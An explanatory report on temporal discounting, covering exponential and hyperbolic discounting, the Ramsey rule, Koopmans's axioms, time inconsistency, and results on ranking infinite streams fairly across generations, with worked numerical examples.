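# Temporal discounting: how an agent weighs present and future outcomes

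## What a discount factor is and which periods it makes important

Temporal discounting means giving an outcome less weight because it comes later. A saver who would rather have £100 today than £104 next year discounts money at more than 4% a year. Economists use discounting to describe how people save and borrow, governments use it to compare the cost of a dam now with the flood damage it would prevent decades later, and game theorists use it to represent how patient players are. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, agents commonly maximise the discounted sum of their rewards.

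In most uses of discounting, a single number, the discount factor, sets the weights on present and future outcomes. A small change in it can shift an agent's concern from the next few periods to the next few centuries. Philosophers and economists disagree about what the number should be, most sharply when the later outcomes affect people who do not yet exist. Much of that disagreement depends on how fast the weights fall.

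### The discounted sum

Take an agent (a person, a government or a program) that must choose among streams of outcomes. A stream is a list x₀, x₁, x₂, … with one number per period, where x₀ measures how good the present period is, x₁ the next one, and so on. The discount factor, γ, is the weight of an outcome one period ahead relative to the same outcome now, and it usually lies between 0 and 1. An agent that applies the same factor in every period, a practice known as exponential discounting, gives an outcome t periods away the weight γ^t and ranks streams by the discounted sum:

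V = x₀ + γx₁ + γ²x₂ + γ³x₃ + …

The present value of a single outcome x at time t is γ^t·x, and V is the present value of the whole stream. Only the present period counts if γ = 0, and all periods count equally if γ = 1. But with γ = 1, the sum over an endless future may be infinite, and an agent can't choose between two streams by comparing infinite totals. Any γ below 1 keeps the sum finite as long as the outcomes stay within fixed limits. This is a large part of the discount factor's appeal to engineers, who often want a machine to run indefinitely.

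The discount rate expresses the same information as the discount factor, but as a percentage. A rate of r per period corresponds to γ = 1/(1+r), so a rate of 5% is a factor of about 0.952, and a higher rate means a lower factor. Reinforcement learning textbooks often call γ itself the "discount rate", which can confuse readers who also read the economics literature.

In reinforcement learning, the stream of rewards depends on the agent's own actions. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state that depends partly on that action. The environment has the Markov property if the probabilities of everything that comes next depend only on the current state and action. A reward is Markovian if it, too, depends only on the current state and action. Under these conditions the discounted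 sum can be computed recursively, because the value of the future from today equals today's reward plus γ times the value of the future from tomorrow. The agent therefore needs only to estimate the value of each possible next state, rather than list whole futures.

Adding up outcomes period by period also leaves out their pattern over time. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, point out that this rules out any preference for a steady life over one with large ups and downs and the same discounted total. They also quote the economist Paul Samuelson, who wrote the formula down in its modern form, conceding that the wine he drank yesterday affects how much he wants today. A modeller can account for this effect by making yesterday's consumption part of today's state, but this makes the set of states larger and harder to work with.

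### Which periods carry the weight

With a discount factor of γ, the weights on all periods add up to S = 1 + γ + γ² + …. Multiplying this sum by γ removes its first term, so γS = S − 1, and therefore S = 1/(1−γ). By the same method, the weights on the first n periods add up to (1−γ^n)/(1−γ), which is a fraction 1−γ^n of the total. The half-life h is the delay at which an outcome counts half as much as it would now, so γ^h = ½ and h = ln 2/(−ln γ). The total 1/(1−γ) also serves as the effective horizon, the rough number of periods that matter to the agent.

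| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent rate per period | 11.1% | 1.01% | 0.10% |
| Effective horizon (periods) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Half-life (periods) | 6.6 | 69 | 693 |
| Share of weight in first 10 periods | 65% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| Share in first 100 periods | over 99.99% | 63% | 9.5% |
| Share in first 1,000 periods | practically 100% | over 99.99% | 63% |

The effective horizon depends on the gap between γ and 1, so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the horizon by ten, even though γ itself changes by less than one per cent. Outcomes beyond the horizon still count, and they carry between 35% and 37% of the weight in every column. Interpreting a discount factor also requires knowing the length of the period. A factor of 0.99 per year gives an effective horizon of a century, while 0.99 per day gives one of a little over three months and leaves an outcome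 a year away with less than 3% of its weight.

For public decisions, the period is normally a year and people quote the discount rate. The next table shows what one unit of future benefit is worth today at four yearly rates.

| Yearly rate | Half-life (years) | Weight at 10 years | Weight at 100 years | Weight at 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.607 |
| 1% | 70 | 0.905 | 0.370 | 0.0069 |
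| 3% | 23 | 0.744 | 0.052 | 1 in 2.6 million |
| 5% | 14 | 0.614 | 0.0076 | 1 in 39 billion |

Lowering the annual discount rate from 5% to 1% raises the present value of an outcome ten years away by a factor of about one and a half. For an outcome a century away the factor is nearly fifty, and for one five centuries away it is about 270 million. The choice of rate therefore matters far more when appraising a store for nuclear waste than when appraising a road resurfacing. Even a rate below 1% has a large effect over a century or more. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Frank Ramsey (1928) used a rate of about three-quarters of one per cent as an illustration. At that rate, enjoyment now counts roughly twice as much as the same enjoyment a hundred years later and four times as much as enjoyment two hundred years later.

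Both tables show weights, but the periods that dominate a decision also depend on the size of the outcomes. If outcomes grow by a factor G each period, each term of the sum is γG times the previous one, instead of γ times. With γ = 0.99 and growth of 0.5% per period, the effective horizon increases from 100 periods to about 198. With growth of 2%, γG exceeds 1, so each period contributes more than the one before it and the sum is infinite despite the discounting.

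### A decision that turns on γ

Suppose an agent can have 10 units of benefit now or 25 units after 20 periods, and nothing else differs. The early gain has a present value of 10 whatever the discount factor γ. The late gain has a present value of 25γ²⁰, which is 3.0 at γ = 0.9, 9.0 at 0.95, 11.1 at 0.96 and 20.4 at 0.99. The two gains are worth the same when γ = (10/25)^(1/20) ≈ 0.955, a discount rate of about 4.7% per period. The agent takes the early gain if its factor is below this value and waits if it is above. In general, a gain of a now and a larger gain of b after k periods are worth the same when γ = (a/b)^(1/k). The corresponding discount rate equals the growth rate that would turn a into b over the delay, so the agent waits if that growth rate is higher than its own discount rate.

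Delaying both options by the same number of periods multiplies their values by the same power of γ, so their ranking doesn't change. This is why exponential discounting is time-consistent. Hyperbolic discounting, which is steep for short delays and shallow for long ones, is not time-consistent.

The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), equals the present value of receiving one unit every period forever, starting now. An agent with γ = 0.9 would trade that stream for any immediate lump sum above 10 units, while an agent with γ = 0.999 would need more than 1,000.

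### Discounting wellbeing and discounting goods

The x's can measure either wellbeing or things that produce it, such as money, food and houses, and the two can have different discount rates. The rate of pure time preference, δ, is the rate at which an agent gives less weight to wellbeing merely because it comes later. The discount rate on goods, r, may be well above zero even when δ is zero. Ramsey pointed out that anyone who can borrow or lend at the rate r must be equally pleased with £1 now and £(1+r) next year, because they can exchange one for the other, but that this doesn't determine how they weigh enjoyment now against enjoyment next year. Frederick and colleagues make the same distinction, using "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence and "time preference" for the preference for immediate over delayed utility.

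*The Positive Theory of Capital*, by the Austrian economist Eugen von Boehm-Bawerk, gives an early and still useful list of other reasons people value later goods less. One is that they expect to be better off later. A peasant after a failed harvest, or a young doctor with no patients yet, values a shilling today above a shilling in ten years because the need for it is more urgent now, even if they care just as much about the future. This reason works in the opposite direction for people whose circumstances will get worse, such as a clerk of fifty who faces a small pension. But the clerk can keep money for later, so a present shilling is seldom worth less than a future one.

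Risk is separate from time preference, and Boehm-Bawerk kept it out of his explanation of interest. People value a one-in-a-hundred chance of £100 at about £1, and they value next year's harvest less because hail may destroy it. Both reductions reflect probability and would apply equally to an uncertain good available this afternoon. Risk is easy to confuse with time preference because a constant hazard produces the same discount curve. If a benefit has a 1% chance of vanishing each year, its expected value after a century is 37% of the original, the same as for a certain benefit discounted at γ = 0.99 per year. Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether an agent is discounting for risk or for time.

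Someone who cares about every month of his life equally can also value goods today above a larger amount later, because he can invest what he has today. Boehm-Bawerk borrowed an example about fishermen who catch three fish a day by hand. They could catch thirty with a boat and net, but they cannot stop fishing for the month it takes to make them. One of them borrows ninety fish to live on and promises to return 180 a month later. He builds the boat and net, catches 900 fish in the following month and keeps 720 after repaying the loan.

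Setting these reasons aside leaves the tendency to undervalue later pleasures and pains "simply because they are future", in Boehm-Bawerk's words. The American economist Irving Fisher later found a way to isolate this tendency. As Frederick and colleagues explain, pure time preference is the rate at which a person would trade consumption this year for consumption next year when the amounts in the two years are equal. Equal amounts remove the effect of being richer or poorer in one of the years, so any remaining preference for the earlier year is due to timing.

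### The Ramsey rule

Two of these reasons combine by multiplication. In one of Boehm-Bawerk's examples, a good would give a man 100 units of satisfaction now, when he is short of things, and 80 later, when he is better supplied. If he also discounts the future by one-eighth, he counts the 80 as 70. The Ramsey rule, r = δ + ηg, expresses the same combination as a sum of rates. In the survey *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves presents the rule as the test a small investment must pass to make the world better on balance.

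Suppose that society ranks futures by total wellbeing, discounted at the rate δ:

V = ∫ e^(−δt) u(c(t)) dt

Here c(t) is consumption per person at time t, u(c) is the wellbeing from consuming c, and e^(−δt) is the continuous-time equivalent of γ^t. For simplicity, the population is constant and everyone alive at a given date consumes the same amount. A small project might reduce consumption today by k units and increase it by one unit at time t.

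1. The cost lowers V by k·u′(c₀), where u′ is marginal utility, the extra wellbeing from one more unit.
2. The yield raises V by e^(−δt)·u′(c(t)).
3. The project breaks even when the two are equal, so k = e^(−δt)·u′(c(t))/u′(c₀). This k is the discount factor for goods at time t.
4. The discount rate is the proportional speed at which that factor falls. Differentiating its logarithm and changing the sign gives r = δ − [u″(c)/u′(c)]·(dc/dt).
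5. Multiplying and dividing the last term by c gives r = δ + [−c·u″(c)/u′(c)]·[(dc/dt)/c], which is r = δ + ηg.

The growth rate of consumption is g. The elasticity of marginal utility, η, is the percentage by which the value of an extra unit of consumption falls when consumption rises by one per cent. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra pound to them if η is constant at 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η is constant at 2.

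If δ = 1% a year, η = 1.5 and g = 2%, the rule gives r = 1% + 1.5 × 2% = 4%. Over a century, consumption rises about 7.4 times, so an extra unit does roughly one-twentieth as much good as it would today. Pure time preference multiplies that by 0.37, leaving a weight of about 1 in 55. Most of the reduction comes from expecting future people to be rich, and with δ = 0 the rate would still be 3%. If consumption instead shrank by 1% a year, with δ = 0, the rate would be minus 1.5%, and a unit of goods would count for more the later it arrived. People who use the same 4% rate may therefore disagree completely about the moral standing of future people, while those who agree about it may use very different rates because they expect different growth.

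Ramsey derived the rule by asking how a nation should divide its income between saving and spending. He found that along the best path, the marginal utility of consumption falls at the rate of interest minus the rate at which the nation discounts utility. Since marginal utility falls at ηg, r = δ + ηg. Here r is the return on capital, and the equation holds because the nation is saving the right amount. Real societies may save too little, and then additional capital earns more than δ + ηg.

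Greaves shows that the Ramsey rate and the return on capital apply to different choices when they differ. Suppose the Ramsey rule gives 4%, other available investments return 6%, and a proposed sea wall returns 5%. Building the wall does more good than consuming the money now, but the other investments do more good still. The Ramsey rate is the correct test for choosing between the wall and consumption, while the return on capital is the correct test if the money will be invested in any case. Part of the long dispute over "the" discount rate comes from people having different choices in mind.

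### Where the formula came from

Economists described the psychology of waiting long before they had a formula for it. In *Statement of Some New Principles on the Subject of Political Economy* (1834), John Rae attributed differences in national wealth to the strength of a people's "effective desire of accumulation", as Frederick and colleagues recount. Concern for one's heirs and habits of self-restraint strengthened this desire, while the uncertainty of life and the pull of immediate pleasures weakened it; he observed that sailors and soldiers were spendthrifts. Boehm-Bawerk added in 1889 that people picture their future wants incompletely. Ramsey introduced a mathematical treatment in 1928 but left pure time preference out of his main model as "ethically indefensible", a judgment that moral philosophers still dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational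 Welfare Economics* quote an earlier after-dinner talk in which he remarked that the world will one day cool and die, but that the present value of this at compound interest "is almost nothing". Samuelson's five-page article of 1937 then combined all of Rae's and Boehm-Bawerk's motives into one constant rate. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, shows that Samuelson wanted to measure how much satisfaction a person gets from income, and that he had his imaginary subject spread spending over time because the resulting pattern would reveal it. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted sum of utility, and he wrote that "any connection between utility as discussed here and any welfare concept is disavowed". According to Frederick and colleagues, economists nevertheless adopted the formula almost at once, both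 to describe how people behave and to judge public policy.

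## What can be proved about ranking a whole future

Samuelson proposed the discounted sum without arguing that a sensible agent would use it. The economist Tjalling Koopmans supplied an argument 23 years later, in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960). He assumed that an agent's ranking of endless streams of outcomes has a few simple properties. Without explicitly assuming impatience, he proved that any such agent is impatient for broad classes of streams.

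### Why simple axioms lead to a constant factor

Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, corrected technical errors in Koopmans's work and restated his conditions, or axioms. In their version, the agent's ranking has five main properties:

1. Order: the agent can compare any two streams, and if x is at least as good as y and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
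2. Continuity: very small changes in the outcomes never make the ranking jump.
3. Sensitivity: some change in the first period alone makes a difference.
4. Independence: the way the agent trades off the first two periods doesn't depend on what happens in later ones.
5. Stationarity: if two streams begin with the same outcome, deleting it and moving everything else one period earlier leaves their ranking unchanged.

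Two further conditions keep the value of every stream finite. Each stream is exactly as good as some constant stream, and periods far enough away make little difference. A ranking meets all these conditions if and only if it follows the discounted sum

V = u(x₀) + γu(x₁) + γ²u(x₂) + …

for some function u and a single γ between 0 and 1.

Stationarity is the most debatable of the axioms. In an example from the HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, a page for students of economics, a planner who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31. Together with independence, this is enough to produce a constant factor:

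1. Independence lets the agent evaluate the first two periods without looking at the rest, and stationarity extends this to later periods. The value of a stream is then a sum of separate contributions, u₀(x₀) + u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + ….
2. Put the same outcome in front of two streams. Everything else moves back one period, so u₁ takes the place of u₀, u₂ takes the place of u₁, and so on. By stationarity the ranking stays the same. Two sums that always give the same ranking can differ only in their unit and their zero point, so after a suitable choice of zero, each contribution is γ times the one before, with the same γ throughout.
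3. Let W(a) be the value of receiving a in every period forever. This means receiving a now and then the same stream again one period later, so W(a) = u(a) + γW(a), which gives u(a) = (1−γ)W(a). If γ were 1, u(a) would be zero for every a and the first period would never matter, contrary to sensitivity. If γ were above 1, things that are good to have forever would be bad to have once. That leaves only values below 1.

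An agent with γ = 0.5 and an agent with γ = 0.9999 both satisfy every axiom, so the theorem supports a constant discount factor but does not determine its value. The third step also assumes that W(a) is finite. For a perfectly patient agent, a good outcome repeated forever has no finite total, so the assumption fails and the proof gives that agent no reason to start discounting.

### Plans that people later abandon

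Koopmans's axioms describe a ranking made at a single date and don't determine what the agent will prefer tomorrow. Strotz (1955) had already studied that question in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He imagined a consumer who has a fixed stock to use up over several years and who gives wellbeing at delay D the weight λ(D). The best plan makes λ(D) times marginal utility equal at every date, because otherwise moving a unit from one date to another would raise the total. When the consumer reconsiders later, every remaining date is closer. The old plan is still best only if the relative weights of those dates haven't changed, which is true at every date only if λ falls by the same proportion in each period. In Strotz's illustration, 1957 and 1958 must have the same relative importance in 1957 as they had in 1956. According to the HET Website's *Varying Time Preference*,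 Ramsey had argued in 1928 that a person who discounts at a changing rate will revise his plans as the future gets closer.

Suppose the weights are 1 for this year, ½ for next year and ⅓ for the year after, and wellbeing is the logarithm of consumption. The best plan then divides the stock in proportion to the weights, so a consumer with 110 units plans to use 60, then 30, then 20. A year later, 50 units remain, and the two years left have weights of 1 and ½. The consumer now wants to use 33.3 units this year and 16.7 the next, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

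Those weights follow the formula 1/(1+D), a simple case of hyperbolic discounting. The same formula can reverse a choice between two payments. With D in months, compare 60 now with 100 in a month, and then add five months to both delays:

| Discounting | Delays | Value of 60 | Value of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/(1+D) | now and 1 month | 60 | 50 |
| A/(1+D) | 5 and 6 months | 10 | 14.3 |
| γ = 0.5 per month | now and 1 month | 60 | 50 |
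| γ = 0.5 per month | 5 and 6 months | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The hyperbolic discounter plans to wait for the 100 when both payments are months away. It values the two equally, at 40 each, when the smaller payment is half a month away, and prefers the 60 after that. The exponential discounter with γ = 0.5 takes the 60 in both cases, because the later payment is always worth 50/60 of the earlier one. The hyperbolic discounter's discount rate is 100% for the first month of delay and only 17% for the sixth. Loewenstein and Prelec's more general formula of 1992, (1+aD)^(−b/a), lets a researcher adjust how quickly the rate declines. It gives a value of A/(1+D) when a and b are both 1, and it approaches exponential discounting as a approaches zero.

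Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced a simpler model of present bias in 1968, and David Laibson made it popular among economists in the 1990s. It gives the present a weight of 1 and later periods the weights βγ, βγ², βγ³ and so on, with β between 0 and 1. The discount factor is therefore βγ between now and the next period, and γ between any two neighbouring periods after that. With β = 1 the model is ordinary exponential discounting. Economists call it the β-δ model because they usually write δ where this report writes γ; that δ is not the rate of pure time preference.

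The effect of β depends on whether the agent knows about it. Suppose a homeowner with β = 0.6 and γ = 1 must repair a roof within four weeks. The job takes 10 units of effort if done in week 1, 14 in week 2, 22 in week 3 and 35 in week 4.

- A naive owner expects to keep to her plans. In week 1 she compares 10 now with 0.6 × 14 = 8.4 and decides to do the job next week. In week 2 she compares 14 with 13.2 and puts it off again, and in week 3 she compares 22 with 21 and does the same. She finally does it in week 4, at a cost of 35.
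- A sophisticated owner predicts her own behaviour. She knows that in week 3 she would put the job off until week 4. In week 2 the real alternative to 14 is therefore 0.6 × 35 = 21, and she does the job. In week 1 she knows this too, and compares 10 with 8.4, so she waits one week and pays 14.
- A committed owner arranges the job before week 1, when β reduces all four costs equally. She picks week 1 and pays 10.

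Strotz described all three cases, though without this model. He used the word "spendthrifts" for people who fail to notice their inconsistency. Others bind themselves in advance or choose the best plan among those they will follow, which he called consistent planning. His examples of binding included Christmas savings clubs with poor returns and his own choice to spread a nine-month salary over twelve months, which cost him interest. He thought people would bind themselves more often if they were sure what they would want later. The sophisticated owner, for example, could lose money by fixing a date for the repair if she found a cheaper builder the week after.

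A reversed choice is only indirect evidence that preferences have changed. Gul and Pesendorfer explain the experimental reversals with a model in which people have consistent preferences and also care about self-control. Where preferences do change, Strotz saw no neutral way to respect a person's wishes, because "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". He tentatively suggested trusting people's decisions about saving a couple of years or more in the future, because none of those dates is close enough to tempt them.

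An agent can be time consistent without discounting by a constant factor. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, separate three properties that writers on discounting often confuse. Stationarity means that an agent's ranking of two options, made on a single day, stays the same if both are delayed equally. Time consistency means that today's ranking of tomorrow's options agrees with tomorrow's ranking. Time invariance means that the agent ranks future streams the same way at every date, with time measured from that date. Any two of these properties imply the third, so an agent that gives up time invariance can be consistent without being stationary.

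One of Strotz's examples shows how preferences can be time consistent without being stationary. He might value champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday. If only the calendar date matters, the weight on that day stays the same as it approaches, and he never changes his mind. But he doesn't value champagne in the same way on the 27th, so his preferences aren't stationary. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz concludes from cases like this that time consistency has some intuitive appeal but stationarity has none. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) combines time consistency with the standard axioms for choice under risk. He derives the recursive formula that reinforcement learning uses for the discounted sum, except that γ may differ from one state and action to another. A constant γ is an extra assumption,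 and it becomes hard to keep when members of a group have different discount factors.

### Treating all periods equally over an endless future

Someone who objects to giving later wellbeing less weight can require equal treatment of periods, meaning that swapping the outcomes of two periods must leave the ranking unchanged. The Pareto condition adds that one stream of outcomes is better than another if it is better in some period and worse in none. In a finite future, ranking streams by their total wellbeing satisfies both conditions. In an endless future, even defining equal treatment takes care. Rearranging infinitely many periods can turn the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … into 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, because both contain infinitely many ones and zeros. The second stream is better by the Pareto condition, so a ranking that satisfies Pareto cannot treat the two as equal. Most theorists therefore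 allow only rearrangements of finitely many periods.

Even this weaker form of equal treatment conflicts with other reasonable conditions. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame, 2007) summarises the main results. Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that a complete and transitive ranking with equal treatment and the Pareto condition cannot be continuous, if two streams count as close when the gap between them is small in every period. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no numerical value function, continuous or not, can represent such a ranking by always giving better streams higher numbers.

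Basu and Mitra's proof needs only streams of zeros and ones. Let q₀, q₁, q₂, … be a list of all the fractions between 0 and 1, and let r be any real number between 0 and 1.

1. Let x(r) be the stream with a 1 in period t if qₜ is below r, and a 0 otherwise. Change one of its zeros to a 1 and call the result x⁺(r). It is better by the Pareto condition, so any value function would leave a gap between the numbers for x(r) and x⁺(r).
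2. Take a larger number s. The stream x(s) has a 1 wherever x(r) does, and in infinitely many other periods too. Move the extra 1 in x⁺(r) to one of those periods, which makes no difference under equal treatment. Now x(s) has all the ones of this stream and more, so x(s) is better than x⁺(r).
3. The gap for s therefore lies entirely above the gap for r. Each real number has its own gap, and no two gaps overlap. But every gap contains a fraction, and there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so the value function cannot exist.

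Diamond's theorem follows from this one. If the ranking were continuous in his sense, every stream would be exactly as good as some constant stream, and the level of that constant stream would serve as the original stream's value.

Basu and Mitra, in *Possibility Theorems for Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams Equitably*, found that some weaker Pareto conditions, or some limits on the range of streams, make it possible again to assign streams numerical values. For instance, a planner could judge each stream by its lowest outcome. This treats all periods equally, but improving any period other than the worst makes no difference to the stream's value.

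An agent can choose between two streams without assigning them numbers, as long as it knows which is better. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that there are complete rankings that satisfy equal treatment and the Pareto condition. As Zame explains it, the proof starts with the comparisons that these two conditions settle: y is better than x if some rearrangement of finitely many periods of y is at least as good as x in every period and better in at least one. This leaves most pairs unranked, so Svensson used a general theorem that any partial ranking of this kind extends to a complete one. The theorem depends on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume that infinitely many selections exist without giving a rule for making them. The proof therefore gives no way to find out how the complete ranking orders two particular streams.

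Zame proved that no construction avoids this problem. Suppose two streams are drawn at random, with each period's outcome equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the event "the first is better" has a definite probability. Rearranging finitely many periods doesn't affect this event, so by a classical theorem its probability is 0 or 1. By symmetry, "the second is better" has the same probability. The two events can't both have probability 1, so both have probability 0 and almost all pairs tie. Some stream x* must then tie with almost every other stream. A small improvement in every period turns most streams into strictly better ones, which should also tie with x*. But a stream and its strict improvement can't both tie with x*, so the event "the first is better" has no definite probability.

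Such sets never appear in ordinary analysis, and proving that they exist requires a strong form of the axiom of choice. Zame concluded that nobody can explicitly describe a complete ranking that treats periods equally. Zame also concluded that the usual axioms of set theory, with the weaker choice principle that is enough for nearly all of economics, do not settle whether such a ranking exists. Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached the same conclusions by a different method. Any ranking that treats periods equally and respects the Pareto condition is therefore either incomplete or impossible to describe explicitly.

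Zame also claimed, mistakenly, that almost all pairs tie under every such ranking, even without the assumption about probabilities. Greinecker and Nielsen corrected this in a paper with the same title as Zame's, *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* They slightly changed Svensson's argument to obtain a complete ranking in which almost no pairs tie, and checked that the error doesn't affect Zame's other theorems. A ranking of this kind can therefore leave almost no ties, but no planner or program could apply it, because nobody can write down how it orders the pairs.

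In the 1990s, Graciela Chichilnisky proposed a weaker requirement than equal treatment. Chichilnisky (2013), in *Sustainable Development*, states two axioms, which rule out a dictatorship of the present and a dictatorship of the future. The present is a dictator if, whenever one stream is better than another, there is some date after which no change to either stream could reverse the ranking. Discounted sums have this property. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, and one stream's discounted sum exceeds another's by 1, then no change from period 528 onwards can reverse their ranking. The future is a dictator if changes to finitely many periods never affect the ranking.

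Chichilnisky proved that some rankings meet both axioms. They add a sum with declining weights, such as a discounted sum, to a term that depends only on how the stream behaves in the very long run. This protects the far future, but it brings back the problem of abandoned plans. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the long-run level of wellbeing has a weight of 10. A sacrifice of 1 unit in period 100 would raise that level by 0.05, but so late that it would hardly change the discounted sum. Today the loss counts as 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 and the gain as 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so the agent plans to make the sacrifice. In period 100 the loss counts as 1 and the gain still counts as 0.5, so an agent that uses the same formula at every date refuses.

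### Alternatives to the discounted sum

Asheim (2016), in *Sustainable growth*, explores the view that people should judge a criterion of fairness between generations by the choices it leads to. Two examples are enough to separate the main criteria. The first is a bottle of wine worth 10 units today that gains one unit every day it stays unopened. The owner can drink it only once, and gets nothing if it is never opened. The second is a pair of streams. Stream A gives 2 units in each of the first million periods and stream B gives 1, and both give 3 in every period afterwards.

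| Ranking | When to open the wine | A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 | Day 89 | A |
| Undiscounted sum | Every later day is better, so no day is best | Both totals are infinite |
| Overtaking | Every later day is better, so no day is best | A |
| Long-run average | All days tie with never opening it | Tie |
| Blackwell optimality | Every later day is better, so no day is best | A |
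| Rank-discounting | All days tie with never opening it | A |

A discounter opens the wine when its daily growth falls to the discount rate. With γ = 0.99 that happens on day 89, when the wine is worth 99 (waiting for day 90 is equally good). With γ = 0.9 the owner opens it at once, and with γ = 0.999 on day 989. But discounting doesn't guarantee that there is a best day to open the wine. If it improved by 2% a day forever, the owner with γ = 0.99 would never open it. Discounting also ranks A and B correctly, where A is ahead by 100 units, but it would do badly if the difference came later. If the streams were identical for the first million periods, discounting with γ = 0.99 would divide the later difference by about 10⁴³⁶⁵.

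Without discounting, the total is larger the later the owner opens the wine, so the owner always has a reason to wait. An owner who always follows that reason never drinks the wine, which is the worst result available. Each comparison is sound, but the set of options has no best member, so the owner can avoid that result only by settling for a day that is good enough.

The overtaking criterion, which goes back to the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, compares running totals instead of infinite ones. One stream is better than another if its running total eventually stays ahead by at least some fixed amount. A leads B by a million units from the millionth period on, so A is better. Swapping two periods doesn't affect the running totals once both periods are over, so the criterion treats periods equally. It also satisfies the Pareto condition. But it is incomplete. It ranks neither 1,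 0, 1, 0, … nor 0, 1, 0, 1, … above the other, because the lead keeps returning to zero. *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón–Zapatero, 2007) proved that no numerical value function can agree with all the criterion's rankings.

The HET Website's page on Koopmans concludes that planners must either discount or count every generation equally, in which case no single generation counts at all. But under overtaking, all generations count equally and a gain to just one of them still makes a stream better, as long as nothing else changes. The page also objects that without discounting, a tiny gain that lasts forever outweighs any loss to the generation alive now. This is harder to answer. Under overtaking, a loss of a million units today is worth accepting for a gain of 0.001 units in every later period, because the running total moves ahead after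 about a billion periods.

The long-run average, called average reward in reinforcement learning, divides the running total by the number of periods and ranks streams by the value at which the result settles. A's lead of a million units shrinks to nothing when divided by ever more periods, so the two streams tie. The wine averages zero whether the owner opens it tomorrow, in a century or never. This criterion treats periods equally, but it violates the Pareto condition and makes the future a dictator in Chichilnisky's sense. It works better for a machine that repeats the same task, such as a lift, where any policy's early mistakes soon become a tiny share of the total.

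Blackwell optimality, named after the mathematician David Blackwell, compares options as the discount factor γ approaches 1. One option is better than another if its discounted sum is higher for every γ above some threshold, a rule that Zame calls the patient limit. A is better than B under this rule because its discounted sum is higher for every γ. The owner of the wine prefers day t+1 to day t whenever γ exceeds (10+t)/(11+t). This threshold rises towards 1 as t increases but never reaches it, so the rule always ranks the next day higher and there is no best day.

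Blackwell proved in 1962 that this cannot happen in a decision problem with finitely many states and actions. Such a problem has finitely many policies that choose an action from the current state alone, and for any given γ one of them is optimal. The value of each policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies can cross only a limited number of times. Above the last crossing, one policy remains optimal. The theorem doesn't apply to the wine because each additional day creates a new state. If the wine stopped improving on day 1,000, the best policy for every γ close enough to 1 would be to open it then.

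Zame lists the patient limit among the criteria that treat periods equally, but his formula breaks ties in favour of the earlier period. One unit now has a higher discounted value than one unit next period for every γ below 1. To remove this bias, one can count an option as better only if its lead stays above some fixed positive amount as γ approaches 1. Under this stricter rule, A still beats B and the wine still has no best day.

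Stéphane Zuber and Geir Asheim proposed rank-discounting, which orders the generations from worst off to best off and applies the weights 1, γ, γ², … in that order. A generation counts for less when others are worse off, regardless of when it lives. If each generation is better off than the one before, the order by wellbeing matches the order in time, and the result is identical to ordinary discounting. If wellbeing declines, later generations receive larger weights. Because the weights don't depend on dates, rearranging even infinitely many generations leaves the ranking of futures unchanged.

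In the example, the first million generations are the worst off, so they come first in the order and A is better. But if everyone after them received only 1 unit while the first million received 3 or 2, infinitely many poorer generations would come before the first million. The first million would then never be counted, and the two streams would tie. The bottle of wine makes no difference for the same reason, because infinitely many days without wine come before the one day with it. Rank-discounting therefore gives up the Pareto condition in some cases to achieve full equal treatment. This is not worthwhile for a single person's bottle of wine, but Zuber and Asheim designed the ranking for generations, where concern for the worst off is more natural.

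### Futures that end

Most of these difficulties disappear if the future has a known last period. The undiscounted sum is then finite, treats periods equally, satisfies the Pareto condition and ranks every pair of streams. Overtaking and the average give the same ranking as the sum, because only the final total matters. The owner opens the wine on the last day, and A beats B by a million units. But the best choice can depend heavily on when that last day comes. Strotz noted that giving all generations equal weight becomes meaningless when infinitely many of them share a limited stock. An equal split of 1,000 units gives 10 generations 100 units each, a million generations 0.001 units each, and infinitely many generations nothing.

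If an agent counts all periods equally but the future has a constant chance h of ending before each new period, the expected total is the discounted sum with γ = 1−h. A perfectly patient owner with a 1% chance of losing the bottle each day opens it on day 89, the same day as an owner with γ = 0.99. Each period's weight is the probability that it occurs, so everyone who turns out to exist counts equally.

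The expected total remains finite only if the risk stays high enough. If there is a 1% chance that the future never ends, every period has a weight of at least 0.01, and an endless good stream again has an infinite expected total. The expected total can be infinite even if the future is certain to end. If the chance of ending is ½ before the next period, ⅓ before the one after, then ¼ and so on, the probability of reaching period t is 1/(t+1), and these probabilities add up to infinity.

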